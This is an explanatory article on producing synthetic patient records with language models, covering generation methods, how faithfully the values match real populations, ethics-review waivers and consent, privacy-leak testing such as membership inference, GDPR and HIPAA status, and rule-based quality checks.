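# Synthetic clinical data from language models: checking accuracy, bias, disclosure and oversight

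## What synthetic clinical data are and how language models produce them

Synthetic clinical data are records of invented patients, generated by a model or an algorithm rather than collected in care or research. They may be tables, clinical notes or questionnaire answers. Since about 2022, more and more researchers have produced them with large language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT series that learn from vast amounts of text to predict which words or digits come next.

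One row of such data, for an invented patient with Parkinson's disease, might look like this:

| Sex | Age at diagnosis | Years of education | MoCA | MDS-UPDRS part I | Part II | Part III | Total | Resting tremor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 61 | 16 | 27 | 5 | 6 | 21 | 32 | Yes |

The values are only illustrative, but in *A text-to-tabular approach to generate synthetic patient data using LLMs*, Tornqvist, Zucker and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to fill columns that included these. MoCA is a cognition test scored out of 30. The MDS-UPDRS rates Parkinson's symptoms in daily life (parts I and II) and in an examination of movement (part III). Each cell holds one patient-related value, meaning any single entry about a patient.

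The row can't be checked against a real chart, because the man it describes doesn't exist. Some mistakes would show within the row. The three part scores have to add up to the total, and a MoCA score of 34 is impossible. Other mistakes appear only when many rows are compared. If 95 of 100 patients are men, or all of them fell ill between the ages of 59 and 63, the dataset is wrong even though every patient in it could exist. Some mistakes matter only for certain uses. The proportion of men matters to someone planning a trial, but not to a programmer checking whether a hospital form accepts the number 21.

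Synthetic data are easy to confuse with three other things. De-identified data are real people's records with names and other identifying details removed. An imputed value is a statistical estimate that fills a gap in a real patient's record. Fabricated data are invented data that someone presents as coming from real patients. The row above would become fabricated data if a researcher listed it as participant 17 of a trial, even if every value stayed the same. A language model can generate records for the other participants too.

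The line between synthetic and de-identified data is less sharp in practice. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026) at NHS England describe how a generator can "erode" real records by adding noise and suppressing small counts until the result passes a privacy threshold. They cite an earlier NHS pilot that worked this way. *A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data* (2026) warns that both kinds of data can keep vulnerabilities or be of poor quality if they are made carelessly.

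People want synthetic data mostly because they cannot get real data. Poulett and colleagues describe approval processes for patient records that are slow and often end in refusal. Smolyak, Bjarnadottir and colleagues, in *Large language models and synthetic health data*, add that some diseases are too rare to yield a large dataset, or change too fast, as COVID-19 did early on. Software teams need records to test a system from end to end before it handles patient data, and teachers need cases for students to practise on. Analysts can build and debug a whole prediction pipeline on synthetic records while they wait for approval to use real ones.

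Prompting a language model also suits low-resource settings because it takes little money and no machine-learning expertise. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found English data in 50 of 59 biomedical studies, and only scattered efforts in other languages, such as German (emergency dialogues) and Arabic (a health chatbot).

### The generation routes

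Prompting an existing model was the main method in 74.6% of the studies that Rao and colleagues reviewed. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, was the main method in 20.3%. Free text made up 78.0% of the data and tables only 13.6%, so published experience with tables is limited despite the enthusiasm for them.

A minimal prompt gives the model only a description of the variables. It names the disease, lists the columns, defines each one, states its type and permitted codes, and asks for a number of rows in a fixed format. It includes no data from the reference population, the real patients whom the synthetic data should resemble, so the model can draw only on what its training text contained about such patients, in journal articles, textbooks and guidelines. This approach is attractive because nobody has to request access to patient records.

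Tornqvist and colleagues worked close to this extreme. They described two research databases to GPT-4, one on Parkinson's disease and one on Alzheimer's, giving the entry criteria and a definition of every column. They added one fictitious patient whose values came from published averages. The model then wrote ten patients at a time, with the columns in a new order each time, until the table was large enough. The real records covered 1,052 Parkinson's patients and 362 Alzheimer's patients. For comparison, the researchers trained three conventional generators on 70% of these records and scored every method against the remaining 30%.

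On the Parkinson's data, GPT-4 scored 0.78 out of 1 for how well the individual columns matched. The best trained generator, a statistical model called a Gaussian copula, scored 0.91, and the real training records scored 0.96. The gap was much smaller for correlations between continuous variables, at 0.95 against 0.97. GPT-4's values varied too little and included few outliers. They were least accurate for brain-imaging measurements, which the authors attribute partly to poor published statistics. That seems right, and it limits this method, because the model can be no better informed than the literature. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these scores don't describe current models.

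*The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records* (2026) describes a newer tool, neopatient, that does the same job in steps. A language model first writes a "recipe" for each patient, which gives demographics and divides the patient's life into segments. The model then describes individual events and names a coding system for each, and the software turns the result into coded records in a standard format.

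Aggregate-statistics prompting adds summary figures to the description, such as means and proportions, but no patient records. In *SynLLM*, Ilaty, Shirazi and Homayouni (2025) gave their models means, standard deviations, minimum and maximum values, category frequencies and some pairwise correlations. They merged categories with very few patients into "Other", since a count of two or three can identify a patient. These figures give the model the location and spread of each variable in the population, but it must fill in any relationships the prompt leaves out. Twenty variables form 190 pairs, and there are further relationships among three or more variables. The main advantage of this approach is that a hospital may be willing to release averages when it would not release patient records.

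In-context examples are sample records in the prompt for the model to imitate. They show units, rounding, how missing entries appear, and some values that occur together. They show very little about spread, because five patients are too few to show how values vary across five thousand. If the samples are real, the prompt also contains real patients' data. Tornqvist and colleagues avoided this by using a made-up average patient as the example. With the older GPT-3.5, adding that one example raised the score for column shapes from 0.64 to 0.70 but slightly lowered the score for relationships between columns, from 0.84 to 0.82.

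Ilaty and colleagues compared these prompts by running 20 openly available models on public datasets for diabetes, stroke and cirrhosis. The four prompts gave the models up to five real rows; variable definitions; definitions plus statistics; or clinical rules (such as that a pregnant patient must be female) without examples. The results are more mixed than their conclusion that rules give the best balance of quality and privacy. On the diabetes data, using rules instead of real rows raised the combined score of Mosaic MPT 7B from 0.39 to 0.67 but lowered that of Zephyr 7B from 0.59 to 0.52.

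*SynLLM* also defines its combined score as a harmonic mean, which penalizes a large gap between quality and privacy, but the numbers in its table are plain averages. OpenChat 3.5 on the cirrhosis data, with rules, scored 1.00 for quality and 0.26 for privacy. The table gives a combined score of 0.63, where the stated formula would give 0.41. The datasets are public, so a model may have seen them in training and may partly reproduce them. Tornqvist and colleagues chose restricted databases for that reason. The safest conclusion from *SynLLM* is that the prompt matters a lot and that nobody can predict which one will suit a given model.

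A model can also learn directly from patient records. Some researchers fine-tune an ordinary language model on rows of records written out as text. Others train a model from scratch on medical events instead of words. The largest example is Comet, from the records company Epic Systems with partners at Microsoft and Yale. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, turned the histories of 118 million patients into sequences of diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and time intervals, and trained Comet to predict the next event. Given one patient's history, Comet can generate any number of possible continuations, one event at a time.

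At the University of Tokyo, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) did something similar with the records of about 356,000 patients in *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*. The simulated laboratory values closely matched the real ones, both test by test and in the correlations between tests (above 0.98 agreement). No prompt-only method in these comparisons had nearly as much information about its reference population.

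This route requires someone to hold the records already, so it is least useful to people who lack access to them. The model also learns the practices of particular hospitals in particular years. The word "synthetic" does not quite fit the output of Comet or the Tokyo simulator, since each simulated future begins with a real person's past.

Questionnaire data can be generated differently, by having the model play a patient. In *Knowledge-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Zero-Shot Psychiatric Data* (2026), the researchers first sample a persona with a sex, age, severity of illness, awareness of symptoms and answering style. They retrieve passages from diagnostic manuals and put both the persona and the passages into the prompt of a small model, Mistral 7B. The model answers each item with its earlier answers in view, so that the patient stays consistent, and each conversation becomes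 one row of data. The method uses no real patient data at any stage. It produces an answer to every item, whereas other prompts might produce only a total score. But the researchers choose how severity and answering style vary, so testing is needed to establish whether the simulated patients differ from one another as real psychiatric patients do.

### Writing values and drawing them

While building their pipeline, Poulett and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o gave nearly every patient a penicillin allergy. This allergy is plausible for any one patient, but a language model writes token by token (a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits) and tends to pick a likely continuation each time. If penicillin is the most likely allergy, the model can choose it for almost every patient. The team now draws each patient's allergy at random according to national prevalence and inserts the result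 into the prompt.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, measured how general the problem is by asking 11 models, including GPT-5.2, for a thousand values from each of 15 standard distributions. When a model wrote all thousand values in one response, the median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions and the best on 40%. When each value came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models passed on none. Within one response, a model can adjust for the values it has already written, for example if there are too many sevens. Separate requests don't include those earlier values, so the model keeps producing the same ones too often. Tornqvist and colleagues had earlier found the same effect with synthetic patients. GPT-3.5's score for column shapes fell from 0.64 to 0.55 when they asked for one patient at a time instead of ten.

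Language models can miss a target distribution even when the prompt states it. In another test, Zhao and colleagues asked six models a thousand times to describe a person in a coat, with population shares for sex and ethnicity and a distribution of heights in the prompt. GPT-4o made 75.0% of the people male, against a target of 49.5%, and none Hispanic, against a target of 20.0%. The standard deviation of height ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm across the models, against a target of 10 cm.

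Alternatively, the model can write a short program that draws random numbers, and a computer can run it. This mostly works, but values can repeat if the model writes and runs new code for each one. This happened with Google's Gemini models in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), probably because the environment started the generator each time from the same seed, the number from which a pseudo-random sequence begins. The draws were sound when the code took its seed from the clock, which Gemini 3.0 Pro did on request and Gemini 2.5 did only sometimes. A single program that generates the whole table in one run avoids this repetition, and a fixed seed is then useful because it lets others reproduce the data.

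Gu and colleagues also found that models of moderate size could turn a supplied random number into a correct draw from a bell curve, so the weakness is in producing randomness rather than in representing the distribution. Models newer than those tested in these two papers may do better, but drawing the values outside the model takes very little computation. A chat assistant may sometimes write values directly and sometimes run code to generate them. The dataset's provenance record, which documents the model, version, date, prompt, inputs, processing and checks behind it, should therefore state which method was used.

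### Marginal and joint distributions

Code has a weakness of its own. It draws exactly what its author specified, and if the author specified each column separately, the columns will have nothing to do with one another. To see why that matters, take sex and haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, which tends to run lower in women before menopause. Suppose 100 real patients and 100 synthetic ones divide up as follows (the numbers are invented):

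| | Real patients | Synthetic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Women, low haemoglobin | 16 | 10 |
| Women, normal haemoglobin | 34 | 40 |
| Men, low haemoglobin | 4 | 10 |
| Men, normal haemoglobin | 46 | 40 |

The real and synthetic groups each contain 50 women and 20 patients with low haemoglobin, so they have the same marginal distributions, which describe each variable alone. Their joint distributions, which describe how the variables vary together, differ. Among real women, 16 in 50 (32%) have low haemoglobin, compared with 10 in 50 (20%) among synthetic women. The synthetic column shows what drawing each variable separately produces on average. Half the patients are women and a fifth have low haemoglobin, so the expected share who are women with low haemoglobin is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A marginal is a sum over the joint distribution, p(x) = Σ p(x, y) with the sum running over y, and many different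 joint distributions add up to the same marginals. A report that compares only averages and percentages, one variable at a time, does not reveal these differences.

The Tokyo simulator gets this relationship right. When asked for the haemoglobin of a 43-year-old woman, it gave heavy weight to her age and sex and shifted its prediction towards lower values. Models that only answer a prompt do less well when the relationship is purely numerical. Zhao and colleagues asked three of them to each generate a thousand pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.5 in one response. All three passed the test on the second number alone but failed when the researchers looked only at pairs in which the first number was positive.

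The opposite error can also occur. The data of Tornqvist and colleagues preserved the relationships between clinical variables well, but the values in individual columns varied too little. This may be because medical writing often describes how variables are related and less often describes how widely patients differ.

### Fidelity, utility and privacy

Fidelity, utility and privacy come up in nearly every evaluation. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data match the reference population statistically, in both marginal and joint distributions. Utility is how well synthetic data reproduce the result that real data would give on a stated task. Privacy concerns what the data could reveal about real people. *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* (2026) separates the three in much this way, though it ties utility to training prediction models. *Synthetic data generation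 methods for longitudinal and time series health data*, a systematic review, treats fidelity as one part of utility. The three are worth separating because a dataset can do well on one and badly on another.

An exact copy of the real table has perfect fidelity and no privacy. More generally, as *Fidelity-agnostic synthetic data generation improves utility while retaining privacy* (2025) explains, the closer the statistical match, the easier it may become to infer something about a real person or to link a synthetic row to a real one. The paper also states that utility can improve when the generator is not designed to reproduce the real data's statistics. For example, a model that predicts strokes needs the features that predict them, but not a faithful distribution of postcodes.

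Fidelity and utility also diverged in Tornqvist and colleagues' results. They trained a classifier on synthetic Parkinson's patients to identify those with severe motor symptoms, then tested it on real patients, a check called "train on synthetic, test on real". GPT-4's data had the worst column shapes of the four methods but produced the best classifier, which scored 0.979 out of 1, against 0.960 for the copula and 0.978 for real training data. The task may have been easy, though. Severity was defined as a high part III score, and the list of variables includes the total score, which contains part III. If the total stayed among the predictors, it would have given the classifier most of the answer, and the high score would be weak evidence of the data's utility.

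High fidelity does not make data clinically sound. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (2026) lists six layers between synthetic data and benefit to patients. Statistical resemblance is the first, followed by biological plausibility, faithfulness to real disease, usefulness for training models, performance in other institutions and populations, and the effect on clinical decisions.

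### Ethical questions and the intended use

Synthetic clinical data raise four ethical questions. The first is whether the values accurately reflect real patients, since a dataset with too few outliers leaves out the people whose care is hardest to get right. The second is whom the data misrepresent. A table that has no Hispanic patients, or that lowers women's anaemia rate to the men's, harms people who are not in it and cannot object. The third is who is told that the data are synthetic. A reader, a student or a patient may mistake invented records for real ones unless someone tells them, and labels get lost when files are passed on. The fourth is who is responsible if a tool built on such data harms a patient. The candidates include the company behind the model, the researcher who wrote the prompt and the hospital that used the tool, and each can blame the others.

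The answers to these questions differ between synthetic datasets. Tornqvist and colleagues argue that the evidence required should depend on the purpose, and the makers of the newer tools have taken that view. The neopatient software is designed to produce records that meet a written specification, and its developers say they are not trying to match real records in every respect. Poulett and colleagues wanted notes quickly for testing software, so they put privacy and a coherent timeline ahead of fidelity and chose the reasons for admission by hand. Their 70 patients suit that purpose but would be useless in a study of how often people come to hospital with those conditions.

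## Ethics review, consent and patient privacy

Anyone planning to make or use synthetic clinical data first has to find out whether the work needs approval from an ethics committee, which in the United States is an institutional review board (IRB). These committees protect people who take part in research and people whose identifiable records researchers use, and an invented patient belongs to neither group. In September 2025 the journal Nature reported that medical centres in Canada, the United States and Italy had waived the usual review for research with synthetic data. The headline, which appears on WashU Medicine's *synthetic data* page, was "AI-generated medical data can sidestep usual ethics review, universities say".

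### What the institutions waived

WashU Medicine, the medical school of Washington University in St. Louis, gives its researchers a web application called MDClone, which computes synthetic tables from the electronic records of the university's hospital network. Some of those records go back to 1997. According to WashU's *MDClone* page, the tables contain no protected health information, the American legal term for identifiable health data, so using them is not human-subjects research and needs no IRB approval. Anyone who wants the underlying records needs IRB approval, even after the university has removed the identifiers and shifted the dates, and pays $150 an hour for staff time, according to WashU's *Levels of MDClone Data Accessibility and Pricing*. In Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data*, WashU's Randi Foraker listed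 not needing IRB approval as one of the benefits.

The research institute at CHEO, a children's hospital in Ottawa, trains models on real records to generate synthetic ones. The CHEO Research Ethics Board's *Research Ethics Guidance* (2025) exempts research from review if it relies only on the secondary use of anonymous information and nothing in the work makes people identifiable. The board distinguishes anonymous information, which never had identifiers, from anonymized information, which had them removed. It isn't clear which category covers a synthetic record, because the record describes an invented patient but comes from a model trained on real patients' records. According to the board, Ontario law allows researchers to use identifiable health information without consent only under a plan that a research ethics board has approved. Training a generator on patient records may therefore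 need approval, if it counts as research, even when using the output does not.

Humanitas, a research hospital near Milan, sought an ethics committee's approval to build synthetic data from patient records. Its SYNTHIA study uses the records of patients with six diseases, including breast cancer, Alzheimer's disease and type 2 diabetes, to test whether synthetic data can partly replace real data. The hospital's information sheet for patients, *Foglio Informativo per il paziente* (2025), names the regional committee that approved the study. The hospital did not ask for specific consent because Italian law lets research hospitals of its kind reuse care data for research. Patients can fill in a form to leave any project that is still running.

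The same document shows how loosely people use the word "anonymous". Humanitas assures patients that it anonymizes all data completely before use and that no key links the data back to them. But according to the privacy notice a few pages later, each patient has a code that authorized staff can link to a name. Data with such a key are pseudonymized, and European law treats them as personal data.

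An institution must therefore make separate decisions about building a generator from real records and about using its output. WashU's waiver covers use of the output, where a waiver is much easier to defend than it would be for building the generator.

### The arguments for and against a waiver

One argument for a waiver depends on how research with human subjects is defined. The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on such research, requires review of data studies only if they use identifiable private information. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) describes similar exemptions for anonymized data in Switzerland and the European Union, whereas the Indian Council of Medical Research requires review whenever researchers use health datasets. In *Synthetic Health Data*, an essay on the ethics of the field, Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024) consider it unclear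 whether the Common Rule covers making or using synthetic data.

But a study that falls outside the definition, and so outside the committee's authority, could still harm someone. WHO describes an experiment in which Facebook altered users' news feeds to see whether emotions spread from person to person. Cornell University's committee did not review it, reasoning that the Cornell researcher had only analysed existing data, and Facebook relied on an internal review. No independent committee examined the manipulation. Synthetic data could also escape independent review if a hospital treats the generator as a software project and the researcher treats its output as data about no one. WHO says researchers should use synthetic data to strengthen privacy and "not as a means of escaping oversight".

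Supporters also point to the lower risk of disclosure. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes a scoping review that found a low risk of leaks when researchers generated synthetic health data by proper methods. That finding is reassuring only if someone has checked the method, and a blanket waiver of ethics review removes one opportunity to do so.

Ethics approval is often slow, which is a better argument for lighter review than for no review. At CHEO, the full board meets once a month and not at all in August, while the chair or a delegate handles low-risk studies, which have no submission deadline. A chair could confirm in the same way that a synthetic dataset needs no further review, and record the reason in writing.

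The main argument against waivers is that patients gave their information to receive care, and nobody asked them about training a generator. WHO describes two views on whether consent is legally required. One is that synthetic records do not replicate anyone, so data protection law may not require it. The other is that the generator learned from personal data that may be impossible to anonymize fully, so in some jurisdictions its makers need consent or another legal authorization. A hospital can rarely trace and ask every patient from the past twenty years, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused, which would distort the data. An opt-out like the one at Humanitas is a reasonable compromise, but if a patient opts out after the model has been trained, deleting their record from the database does not remove its influence on the model.

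Synthetic data can also harm people as members of a group. Susser and colleagues give the example of a life insurer that raises someone's rates because it wrongly believes the person resembles others who became seriously ill. This can happen without any record leaking, even if the person was never in the data. The usual reply is that any health statistic can be misused in this way, and Susser and colleagues accept that nobody can entirely remove the problem without giving up population research. American ethics boards are also poorly placed to deal with it, because under the Common Rule the risks they should weigh do not include the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. A data access committee, which decides who receives a dataset and on what terms, has more control over such misuse.

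The last objection is that synthetic data can still reveal information about real patients. But researchers who cannot get synthetic data may ask for real records instead, which reveal far more. The risk from synthetic data depends mostly on how the data were made.

### Whether patients should have a say

Susser and colleagues argue that synthetic data is usually meant to "take the people out", and that in some contexts institutions should bring them back in. They want patients as well as researchers to help build and evaluate datasets and design the safeguards. Communities likely to be affected could review a proposal at the idea stage, along with a statement of its expected impact, and audit the dataset once it exists. They also worry that researchers will generate patients from hard-to-reach groups because that is cheaper than earning their trust and recruiting them. WHO shares this concern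 and suggests collecting more real data alongside the synthetic data.

Their proposal rests on two grounds that are easy to confuse. Source patients have a claim because the dataset came from their records, and people with the disease have one because they will bear the consequences if the dataset is wrong, whether or not their own records went into it.

When synthetic data are made without any patient record, as with GPT-4's Parkinson's patients and the simulated psychiatric questionnaires, there are no source patients to ask for consent. The published averages behind the Parkinson's data came from real participants, and the models' training text surely included case reports. But each person's contribution is so diluted that asking for consent, or offering a share of the benefits, would make little sense.

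The second claim still holds, and may be stronger for data from a prompted model. A generator trained on records draws on what happened to real people, whereas a prompted model can draw only on what others have written about them. People who live with depression could notice if every simulated patient described it in textbook phrases. So for this kind of data, the people to consult are those the records portray. Susser and colleagues admit that identifying the affected communities may be hard. A panel isn't necessary for 70 invented patients used to test software, but a dataset that will train a screening tool does call for consultation.

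A synthetic dataset may still depend on patient information. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) describes entirely synthetic notes, which the developers made so that their model would not learn from patient documents. It also describes the notes as grounded in real clinical structure and as aiming for fidelity to the population, so some description of real patients must have informed them. The developers call this a strategy for reducing risk and for early validation, and they still expect validation on real documents under proper governance. Ethics review in such a project therefore comes at that later stage.

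### How patient information can leak

| Generation route | Where real patients' data enter | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the variables only | The model's original training text | A published case or a public dataset that the model repeats |
| Aggregate statistics | Summary figures in the prompt | Values from very small groups, and extreme values |
| Real rows as in-context examples | The prompt | The rows themselves, to the model's provider and through copies in the output |
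| Training or fine-tuning on records | The model's parameters | Memorized records, through the output or through access to the model |

Subtracting one summary figure from another can reveal a patient's data. Suppose a hospital reports that 12 patients with a rare disease have a mean age of 54, and that the 11 of them without kidney failure have a mean age of 52. The ages sum to 648 and 572, so the patient with kidney failure is 76. Minimum and maximum values carry a similar risk, because each may belong to a single person. They did no harm in the *SynLLM* prompts, which used public datasets, but a hospital should leave such values out or round them. Institutions may want to review even figures that look safe. The researchers in a hip-fracture study, which the next section describes, needed approval to send summary statistics to commercial models.

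If a prompt contains real patient records and the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the records, whatever the output looks like. The output may also reveal whose records were in the prompt. Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record went into a model or dataset. In a simple attack, the attacker takes the person's real record, finds the nearest synthetic one, and guesses that the person was included if the two are suspiciously close. If the real records came from a registry of HIV patients, knowing that someone was included is enough to reveal their diagnosis.

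Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Risk In Context*, tested how well attackers could identify the real rows used to generate synthetic tables, including tables produced by language models. They drew 32, 64 or 128 real rows from each of 35 public tables on health, finance and public policy, and gave them to seven generators. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B received the rows in a prompt, together with summary statistics. The researchers ran 13 attacks on each synthetic table and kept the most successful. They scored each attack by the chance that it ranked a random row the generator had received above a random row it had not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

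Averaged over all the tables, the best attack scored 0.667 against Llama and 0.587 against GPT-4o mini. Three deep-learning generators trained on the same rows scored between 0.580 and 0.627. An older method called SMOTE, which creates rows by interpolating between real ones, was far more vulnerable, at 0.831. Byun and colleagues conclude that the large pre-trained models are at the upper end of the risk range. That holds for Llama, but GPT-4o mini's score was close to that of the safest deep-learning generator.

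Even a score of 0.587 may overstate the leak. The best of 13 attacks will usually score above 0.5 by chance, and by a wider margin when there are few members to test. By a rough calculation, the best of 13 unrelated attacks on 32 members would score close to 0.6 with no leak. These attacks resemble one another, so the figure for them would be lower. The same effect could partly explain why smaller samples leaked more (0.617 for GPT-4o mini with 32 rows and 0.563 with 128).

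A more practical measure is the share of members an attacker can identify while wrongly accusing only 1% of non-members. This share averaged between 5.4% and 18.1% for the pre-trained models and between 4.2% and 6.1% for the deep-learning generators. The gap of 54 percentage points in the paper's abstract is the largest found, not the average. At the highest average, 18.1%, an attacker who tests 10,000 people, of whom 128 are members, would correctly identify about 23 members and wrongly accuse about 99 other people. Roughly four in five accusations would therefore be false. The result would be much more informative if the attacker already had good reason to suspect someone.

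Byun and colleagues also cut the worst-case score by up to 14 points, while keeping over 90% of the fidelity, by asking for fewer rows at a time, lowering the temperature (the setting for how random each word choice is) without setting it to zero, and adding summary statistics to the prompt. Small batches may reduce quality, though, since GPT-3.5 gave poorer results with one patient at a time.

Models trained on patient records can memorize them. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, compared how the developers of four such generators had tested for membership inference. One team trained a classifier to identify training records ("members"). Another labelled the closest half of the records as members and reported the accuracy, and a third discarded the order of events before measuring distances. All four teams used the same name for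 their tests, but the tests differ too much for their results to be compared.

All four also reported averages, which can hide a serious leak. If an attack identifies 10 of 10,000 patients with certainty and guesses about the rest, its overall score is 0.5005, almost the same as guessing about everyone. The 10 are likely to be people with unusual histories.

Stibbe and colleagues propose testing for memorization patient by patient. The developer adds a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record before training. Nothing in the record predicts the label, so a model that recovers it must have memorized that patient. If π is the probability the model gives to the correct label when choosing between the two, the patient's score is 2π − 1, which is 0 when both labels are equally likely and 1 when the correct label has probability 1. The researchers deliberately overtrained a small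 model on 1,000 real intensive-care and hospital patients so that it would memorize them. The mean score was 0.969 for those patients and −0.002 for 28,560 others. Given enough of a training patient's history, the model also reproduced the next hundred entries almost perfectly. The experiment shows that the test detects memorization, but it does not estimate how often normally trained generators leak patient data.

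*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) reports that a substantial part of what models repeated word for word from clinical notes was standard wording found in many patients' notes, not information about any one person. Copying between notes can also increase the privacy risk. Of the memorized passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% recurred in several of that patient's notes, probably because clinicians often paste yesterday's note into today's. A simple count of repeated text will therefore mislead, and someone has to read the matches. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes such a review for a model fine-tuned on 10,000 records, in which researchers used software to find identifying details in the output and then checked each one by hand against the original.

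In attribute inference, an attacker who already knows some facts about a person, such as age, sex and postcode, uses the synthetic data to work out another, such as a psychiatric diagnosis. This is harder to judge because an accurate guess does not prove a leak. If the data show that most 80-year-olds in a district take blood-pressure tablets, anyone can guess that a particular 80-year-old there does, even if that person's record was never used to produce the data. A fair test compares the accuracy of guesses about people whose records were used with that for similar people whose records were not. Only the extra accuracy for the first group comes from their records. Accuracy common to both groups is a matter of group harm.

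### Status under GDPR and HIPAA

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about anyone who is identifiable, directly or indirectly. Nisevic, Milojevic and Spajic (2025), in *Synthetic data in medicine*, sort synthetic data into three types. Fully synthetic data contain no real values and probably fall outside the GDPR, depending on the context. The GDPR does cover partially synthetic data, which keep some real variables, and hybrid data, which combine real structures with synthetic values.

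Data labelled "fully synthetic" may still be personal data, however. The overtrained model of Stibbe and colleagues generates every entry itself, yet it could complete a real patient's history. Nisevic and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and note that a record without direct identifiers may still identify someone when the disease is rare or the population small. In *Are synthetic health data 'personal data'?*, a 2023 report for the UK medicines regulator, the British health policy think tank PHG Foundation also concludes that whether synthetic data are personal depends on whether someone could realistically identify a person from them.

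Training a generator on identifiable records or pasting them into a prompt is processing of personal data and needs a legal basis, even if the output is anonymous. Humanitas relies on the GDPR's provision for scientific research together with Italian law, and carried out a data protection impact assessment.

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. They can de-identify data by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The first method suits real records with fields removed. It would not detect a memorized combination of diagnoses in a synthetic table, which may seem to pass easily because it has no names or record numbers. The expert method fits synthetic data better because someone has to measure the risk.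 Scholars disagree about whether data protection law does or should apply to synthetic data, according to Susser and colleagues, who think the answer will often depend on the dataset.

WashU's reasoning also moves between HIPAA, which defines "protected health information", and the Common Rule, which determines what counts as human-subjects research. The two usually lead to the same answer, but an institution should check each. If the data go into a clinical product, medical device and AI law may also apply.

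### Questions for a review board

The order matters because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary.

1. Does information from real patients enter at any stage, as training records, example rows or summary figures? If none does, the board can go straight to question 6.
2. What entitles the researchers to use that information? They may have consent, a legal exemption or an earlier approval, and patients may have a right to opt out, which has to be available before training starts.
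3. Who else will receive it? If the model runs outside the institution, the board needs to know whether the provider stores prompts or trains on them, and what the contract allows.
4. Which patients would be easiest to recognize? Researchers should be able to state the size of the smallest group and what they did about extreme values and rare diseases.
5. How did the researchers test for leaks? A useful answer compares people whose records went in with people whose records did not, reports how many members an attacker could name at a low rate of false accusations, and gives results for the most unusual patients separately.
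6. What will people use the data for, and who will get them? A public download needs stronger evidence than a file that stays on a hospital server.
7. Who could suffer if the data are wrong, and has anyone asked them? WHO suggests that committees request an assessment of the effects on equity and the results of any tests for bias.
8. What change would bring the project back to the board? A new purpose, a new recipient or a plan to combine the data with real records would each be a good reason.

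## Checking generated values against real patient records

A synthetic dataset can pass ethics review and still describe patients unlike those of any hospital, so its makers run a series of checks, starting with those that take the least effort. They look for impossible values, then compare the distribution of each variable with real records, then the relationships between variables. Finally, they test whether a model built on the synthetic data works on real patients. All the checks except the first need real records. A researcher who can't see those records can send the synthetic dataset to the hospital that holds them, and the hospital can run the remaining checks and return only the scores.

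### Ranges and logical rules

Each column has a set of permitted values, and a short script can find every entry outside it. For example, the Barthel Index rates how independently a patient does daily activities such as eating, dressing and walking. It runs from 0 to 100 in steps of five, so a score of 37 is an error. The script can also look for duplicate rows and unknown codes.

Logical rules check whether the value in one column is possible given the values in others. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues applied several such rules to tables from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (*Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, 2026). Each model was given summary figures for 1,000 Japanese patients with hip fractures and produced 1,000 synthetic patients. Japanese hospitals bill rehabilitation in units and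 can bill at most nine a day, so one rule capped each patient's total. A patient who stays 20 days and starts rehabilitation three days after admission can have at most 9 × (20 − 3 + 1) = 162 units. Claude's table broke this rule in 24 rows, and the other two tables never did.

A rule has to separate impossible records from unusual ones. In 44 of GPT-5.6 Sol's rows, a patient with a fracture below the neck of the thigh bone received a partial hip replacement. No patient in the real sample had that combination, but it can happen, so the researchers marked those rows for review instead of counting them as errors. Running every rule on the real data first also helps, because a rule that many real records violate is a bad one.

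Escudié, Barnes and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of generators breaking such rules in *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets*. They trained seven generators on records from the German cancer registries, using a million cases for most of them. Each record has one column for the full diagnosis code and another for its three-character category, so a patient coded C50.4 must also have C50. One generator, a probabilistic graphical model called PGM, reproduced the distribution of every single column almost perfectly. Yet the two codes disagreed in 93% of its rows, and in 8% the patient's sex ruled out the cancer. The best of the generators trained on the full data, PrivSyn, mismatched the codes in 0.08% of rows.

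A fine-tuned language model in the same comparison, GReaT, broke none of the rules but produced only 73% of the pairs of values that occur in the real data, against 94% for PrivSyn. Part of that gap arose because GReaT was so slow that the researchers trained it on 10,000 cases and generated only 10,000, which gave rare combinations less chance to appear. A generator that produces mostly common types of patient will break few rules, so a low error rate is better evidence of quality when the generator also reproduces most of the pairs in the real data.

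It is better to correct the generator and run it again than to delete the invalid rows. With PGM, deletion would have left about 65,000 of a million patients. Escudié and colleagues warn that deletion can bias the remaining data even when few rows are invalid. For example, if some women in the table have prostate cancer, deleting their rows lowers the number of women, and probably the number of older women most of all.

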